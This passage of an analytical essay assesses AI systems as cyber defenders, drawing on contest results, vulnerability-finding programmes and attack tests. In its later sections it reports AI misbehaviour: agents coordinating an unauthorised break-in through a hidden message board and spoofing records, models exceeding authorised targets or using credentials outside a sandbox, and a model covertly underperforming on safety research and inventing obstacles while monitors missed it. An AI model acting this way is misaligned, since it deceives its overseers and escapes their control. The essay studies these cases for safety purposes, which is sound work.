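Only the combination of all three measures worked well. It reduced deceptive beliefs by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value, without a significant loss in test scores. This is probably because mutation supplied new beliefs to choose from, the changing test made old tricks less useful, and better evaluators steered selection towards true value. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so two of them might have been enough.

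For a defender, this would mean trying varied successors, regularly replacing test incidents and developing better ways to judge what each successor really does. Improving those judgments would be much harder than in the simulation, where Eicher could improve the evaluators by changing a number.

### When competition helps the user

Competition can also work in people's favour. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user can sometimes do about as well with several misaligned AI systems as with one perfectly aligned system, provided the misaligned systems' faults differ in the right way.

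Suppose two drug companies each offer a doctor an AI adviser. Each adviser scores a prescription by the patient's health, plus 0.2 if the drug is its own company's. If the doctor prescribes exactly one of the two drugs, the average of the two scores is the patient's health plus 0.1 whichever she chooses, so the biases cancel even though neither adviser is trustworthy.

In general, let $u$ be the user's utility and $U_i$ the utility of provider $i$. Both depend on the user's action $a$ and the state of the world $y$. The condition is that some weights $w_i$, none of them negative, and some constant $c$ satisfy

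$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action and every state. In one version of the model, each provider commits to a way of answering, and the user tries them all and picks the best. Collina and colleagues prove that, in any equilibrium, the user's expected utility is at most $2\varepsilon$ below what a perfectly aligned provider would give her.

The drug example, where $\varepsilon$ is zero, shows why:

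1. Suppose the doctor is getting worse advice than a perfectly aligned adviser would give.
2. Either company could win her over by offering that perfect advice.
3. In equilibrium, neither company would gain by doing so, which means that the average of their scores wouldn't rise either.
4. But that average is the patient's health plus a constant, and better advice would improve the patient's health. The average would therefore rise, which is a contradiction.

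Collina and colleagues also tested whether the condition is realistic. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios using 100 differently worded prompts, each an imperfect attempt to capture the same person's moral judgement. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single version. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 75%. On films, a plain average did worse than the best single version, so adding more systems doesn't help unless the weights are right.

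Rival AI systems might easily fail this condition. If every provider also valued giving AI systems more control over resources, every weighted average would include that bias and nothing would cancel it. Omohundro's argument that almost any AI system would seek resources is a reason to expect such a shared bias.

The theorem also assumes that the AI systems only give advice, and that a person judges the advice correctly and decides what to do. It could support buying security advice from several companies with different interests, but it doesn't cover a rival that acts without asking anyone.

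A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers many users who want different things. If providers can tailor their systems to each user, competition still serves each user well under a similar condition. If every provider must offer the same system to everyone, the condition no longer guarantees this, and some equilibria can leave all users with almost no useful information. A provider may withhold information that would help one user because it dislikes what another would do with it. A single defender for all of humanity would be closer to the case where everyone gets the same system, while many local defenders would be closer to the case with tailored systems.

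### Whether cooperation survives selection

Defenders would also need to cooperate with each other, and cooperation can survive selection. In an early experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. In each round, one member of a pair could give money to the other, who received twice the amount given. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its money while others give. Donors could see how generous the recipient had recently been. After each game, the richest half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

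Vallinder and Hughes ran this experiment for ten generations, five times for each model. Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined slightly in all five with GPT-4o, and grew only weakly and unreliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Small differences at the start may have mattered a great deal. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their money on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

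When agents could also spend resources to punish each other, groups of Claude agents did better and groups of Gemini agents did worse. Gemini agents used punishment in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in fewer than 0.1%. An alliance of defenders that punished every suspected cheat could likewise waste resources it needed to defend against attackers.

Claude's cooperation may have grown because the rewriting itself favoured generosity, rather than because of selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a control without selection, which could have settled this.

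*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer models in a repeated game where two players can cooperate or exploit each other. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then competed in simulated populations of 12. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two.

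Self-improvement favoured different strategies in different models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones improved most, and their share of takeovers rose from 2% to 23%. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the same procedure mainly helped the cooperative strategies, which then won 70% of the time.

The results also depended on how many agents started out aggressive and whether moves could go wrong. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggression would have taken over in 67% of runs by chance alone. It took over in only 12% to 65%, depending on the model and prompt, so cooperation still had an advantage. But when each move also had a 10% chance of coming out wrong, the range rose to 52% to 77%, and most of that advantage disappeared. Defenders under attack would often misread each other's actions, which is a good reason to form an alliance before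 aggressive systems become the majority.

Large groups may be harder to keep cooperative. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that when users copy the best-performing agents, large populations tend to end up with poor outcomes for everyone. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that this appears to conflict with the results for groups of 12, and leaves open whether the difference comes from population size or from how agents copy each other.

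## How AI defenders have performed in practice

Simple AI defenders have faced real attackers for years. Banks use models that learn what normal payments look like and flag suspicious ones within milliseconds, and email providers use similar models to catch phishing. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, calls such systems defensive AI and wants the United States to extend them to new jobs, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and spotting tampering in power grids.

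These models each do one narrow job, and even accurate ones raise many false alarms. If 1,000 in a million payments are fraudulent, a model that correctly classifies 99% of both fraudulent and honest payments will block 990 frauds and 9,990 honest payments. A bank can correct these mistakes by texting its customers, but a defender that disconnected hospitals on equally weak evidence would do great harm.

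Newer defenders look for flaws in software before attackers can use them, and some also write the fixes. They are better evidence about a future defender of humanity because they run on general-purpose language models and their makers have published measurements.

### A contest in automatic repair

The US military's research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real programs without human help. *SoK* (2026), a paper reviewing the contest, calls the final in August 2025 the largest evaluation of its kind.

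The organisers planted most of the flaws, so they could count how many the systems missed. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the systems in the final found 54 planted flaws in 63 challenges and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for flaws of this kind.

Teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, but published success rates differ because they use different totals. DARPA reports that teams found 86% and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Its percentages for the final fit a total of 63 planted flaws. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 known flaws, which lowers the rates to 77% and 61%. DARPA describes its 68% as the share of found flaws that teams patched, but that share is 80% (43 of 54).

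Repairs were fast and cheap. A patch took 45 minutes on average. Each successful task cost about $152, but a task could be repairing a flaw, proving that one existed or assessing a report of one. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws they repaired. That figure includes the cost of several teams searching the same software but excludes the wages of the people who built the systems. For comparison, companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a single flaw.

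The systems did worse on real flaws in C, the language much of the world's basic software is written in. They found six but patched none, and all 11 of their patches for real flaws were in Java. After the contest, DARPA offered the seven finalists up to $1.4 million to work on important software in use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 more vulnerabilities by March 2026.

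### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest models for security work, has run into a shortage of people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports what happened to the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain:

| Stage reached by May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
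|---|---|
| The model reported and rated them | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| Checkers confirmed that they were real | 1,587 |
| Checkers confirmed that they were also that severe | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Many of the reports were also recent, so more patches were still to come. Companies that could fix their own code patched it much faster. Users of a related product, Claude Security, used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

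By September the backlog had grown. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 of them as fixed, while its dashboard gave 421. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability information, but anyone can compare the two numbers. Even at the dashboard's rate of about 84 fixes a month, maintainers would need about two years to fix the roughly 2,100 flaws they already knew about that the ledger didn't list as fixed.

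Claude also overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A defender that did this on a larger scale would waste the time of the people it relied on. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, since a description of an unpatched flaw is useful to attackers. But without them, outsiders can't check most of the flaws in Anthropic's total.

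Results are better where a defender works with a well-staffed team. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), a Mozilla engineer says each round with a new model has left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results. Firefox is probably getting safer, but a stronger model can still find flaws that the last one missed, and an attacker with that model could find them too.

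Anthropic (2026) concedes that Glasswing hasn't yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough. In October it launched a free scanning service for open-source projects. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that maintainers who sign up get reports sooner, though the reports may contain mistakes. This gives volunteers more checking to do. Repair is speeding up in some places. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.

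### Stronger models for vetted defenders

A model that can find flaws to fix can also find flaws to exploit, so Anthropic sells one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If a user asks Fable to test a network by attacking it or to write code that exploits a flaw, Fable refuses and an older model answers instead.

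Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security teams. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that these teams get fewer filters in exchange for closer monitoring. OpenAI has a similar policy. The first released version of GPT-6 Astra reviews and patches code but doesn't write working demonstrations of attacks, and OpenAI planned to relax this restriction for defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

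Vetted defenders get an advantage. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. Some of these flaws may have been in Mythos 5.2's training data, so it would probably do worse on unknown ones.

The defenders' advantage lasts only until attackers get an equally good model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2025 that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the leaders in hacking skill. Its later tests found a smaller gap, though it warns that the results don't predict how soon such models will match the jump Mythos Preview made. If a backlog of known flaws takes two years to clear and the lead lasts less than one, attackers will have equally good tools while many of those flaws are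 still open.

Vetting also leaves people out. Glasswing started with about 50 partners and added about 150 more (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), but a small water company may never apply. The policy lets a private company decide who counts as a defender. That may be tolerable for software security, where other companies sell similar tools, but it would be much harder to accept in a system that protected everyone.

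### Attack with nobody watching

Attackers' skills have grown at least as fast. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted route in. In April, the institute had reported the first model to break into a small, weakly defended network, which did have a planted route.

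Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Besides running familiar hacking tools, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute concluded that both models fit OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk, which OpenAI defines partly as the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

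The test measured attacking skill but not how an attacker fares against an active defender. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off its safeguards. The $168 cost of taking over a whole network is also not comparable to DARPA's $152 per task, which covered a single step in repairing a program.

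A security team could make a great difference, especially against slow attacks. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour. GPT-6 Astra would then stay hidden for its median time in only about 1% of attacks:

$$0.9^{42.6} \approx 0.01.$$

GPT-6.2 Astra would stay hidden in about 20% of attacks at its shorter median time, and in 57% at the speed of its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The 10% is invented, and a model that knew about the team might slow down to avoid it. But the example shows how much protection a defender loses if only the attackers get faster.

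The first sign of change outside the laboratory was a rise in software patches. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. He also reported a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if its agent crashes a machine, while a defender whose agent does so causes the kind of damage it was meant to prevent.

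Two months later the centre had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using cheap models and ready-made software to exploit only known weaknesses. This is fairly good news for defenders, because ordinary precautions still work. It also suggests that holding back the strongest models doesn't stop attackers who can do enough damage with weaker ones.

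### The break-in at Hugging Face

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how models that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company, Hugging Face, in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved.

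For defence, the main questions are who noticed the attack, how fast, and whether AI helped to stop it. The timing is discouraging because the attack lasted several days. The investigation covers 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* counts more than 70,000 messages on the board between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. That averages almost 3,900 a day over those 18 days, which even a monitor that only counted messages should have detected.

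The investigation helps little with the other two questions because it set out to explain the attackers' behaviour. Three people worked on it at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Of the transcripts they examined, 7% were spoofed, meaning the records were false. A defender that reconstructed an attack from the attackers' own records could be fooled by such falsehoods, so it would need logs that the attackers couldn't reach. Future incident reports would be more useful if they always gave the times of the first intrusion, first alarm and final containment, and recorded whether a person or a program raised the alarm.

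In other escapes over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing passwords or keys left exposed. Better routine security would have prevented many of these cases without an AI defender.

### Whether the models stay within their orders

A model strong enough to defend a network can also attack one, so its owners need to know that it will stay within the limits they set. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

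In September, the AI Security Institute reported a less encouraging result than OpenAI's. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be right, because the tests present different temptations. OpenAI modelled its test on a past incident, and a good score on it was a poor guide to whether the model would make a different kind of attack.

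Anthropic's defenders have also improved on one such measure. Pogorelec reports a test in which Anthropic weakened the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But a defender would have many such opportunities, and with a 3.1% chance of overstepping each time, it would have a 96% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so it may behave less well when it doesn't suspect a test.

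A model can also fail its owners by deliberately underperforming without saying so. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. It completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work was for capabilities research, and about 10% when told it was for safety research. The model didn't mention that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

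A gap of this size is hard to notice in everyday work. An overseer would need about 490 independent graded items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An AI defender's owners rarely have such data, because no two attacks are alike and nobody knows how well the defender could have done.

The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The model's values may therefore have been reasonable. But a defender that secretly does worse work whenever it has doubts is dangerous even if those doubts are justified, because its owners will think they are protected when they aren't.

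This is also one of the clearest signs so far of unwanted change within a real lineage. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap, but in GPT-6 Astra the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Nobody chose the change, even though people were in charge of the training. It is unclear whether the model's goals had shifted or only its willingness to act on them.

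### How models treat other models

An AI defender has to act against other AI systems, perhaps including copies of itself. The break-in at Hugging Face offers some evidence about whether AI agents would do this, and most of it is discouraging. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. At least one refused because it judged that another agent was acting maliciously. A defender would have to raise the alarm as well as refuse.

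No one had told these agents to guard anything, and their shared task gave them a reason to work together. A model told to watch the others might have behaved much better. The incident therefore doesn't show whether the agents acted out of loyalty to other AI systems or because they shared an interest in the result. OpenAI's finding on safety research doesn't settle this either, since a model that is reluctant to teach others to evade monitors isn't clearly protecting them.

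Researchers could test whether an AI guard is more lenient towards other models, or copies of itself, than towards people. They would have a model guard a network and let it discover an intruder breaking the rules. The intruder would be a person in some trials, an unrelated model in others and a copy of the guard in the rest. For each type of intruder, researchers would count how often the guard reports it, ignores it or helps it. They would also have to hide the purpose of the test, because a model may report everything if it infers that it is being tested.

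### Who improves these defenders

People have made most of the improvements in this record. Teams in DARPA's contest had a year between the semifinal and the final to rebuild their systems. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview in April to Mythos 5.2 in November, with at least two versions in between, and its staff decided when to train and release each one. None of these models replaced itself. The record therefore shows that people can strengthen a defender quickly, but it provides very little evidence about whether a defender would keep its goals while strengthening itself.

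These defenders also guard bounded systems, such as a browser, a bank's payments or a company's network, where people can usually recover from a failure. Few change themselves in any lasting way as they work. The Astra models that carried out attacks in the Zero Energy test came closer to this by building their own tools.

People may soon have a smaller part in defence too, because Anthropic's long-term goal is to automate most of the sorting and patching of flaws. But the maintainers who now slow down repairs also catch the model's mistakes. Garrity recalls that Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, found that three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and only one was a real vulnerability.
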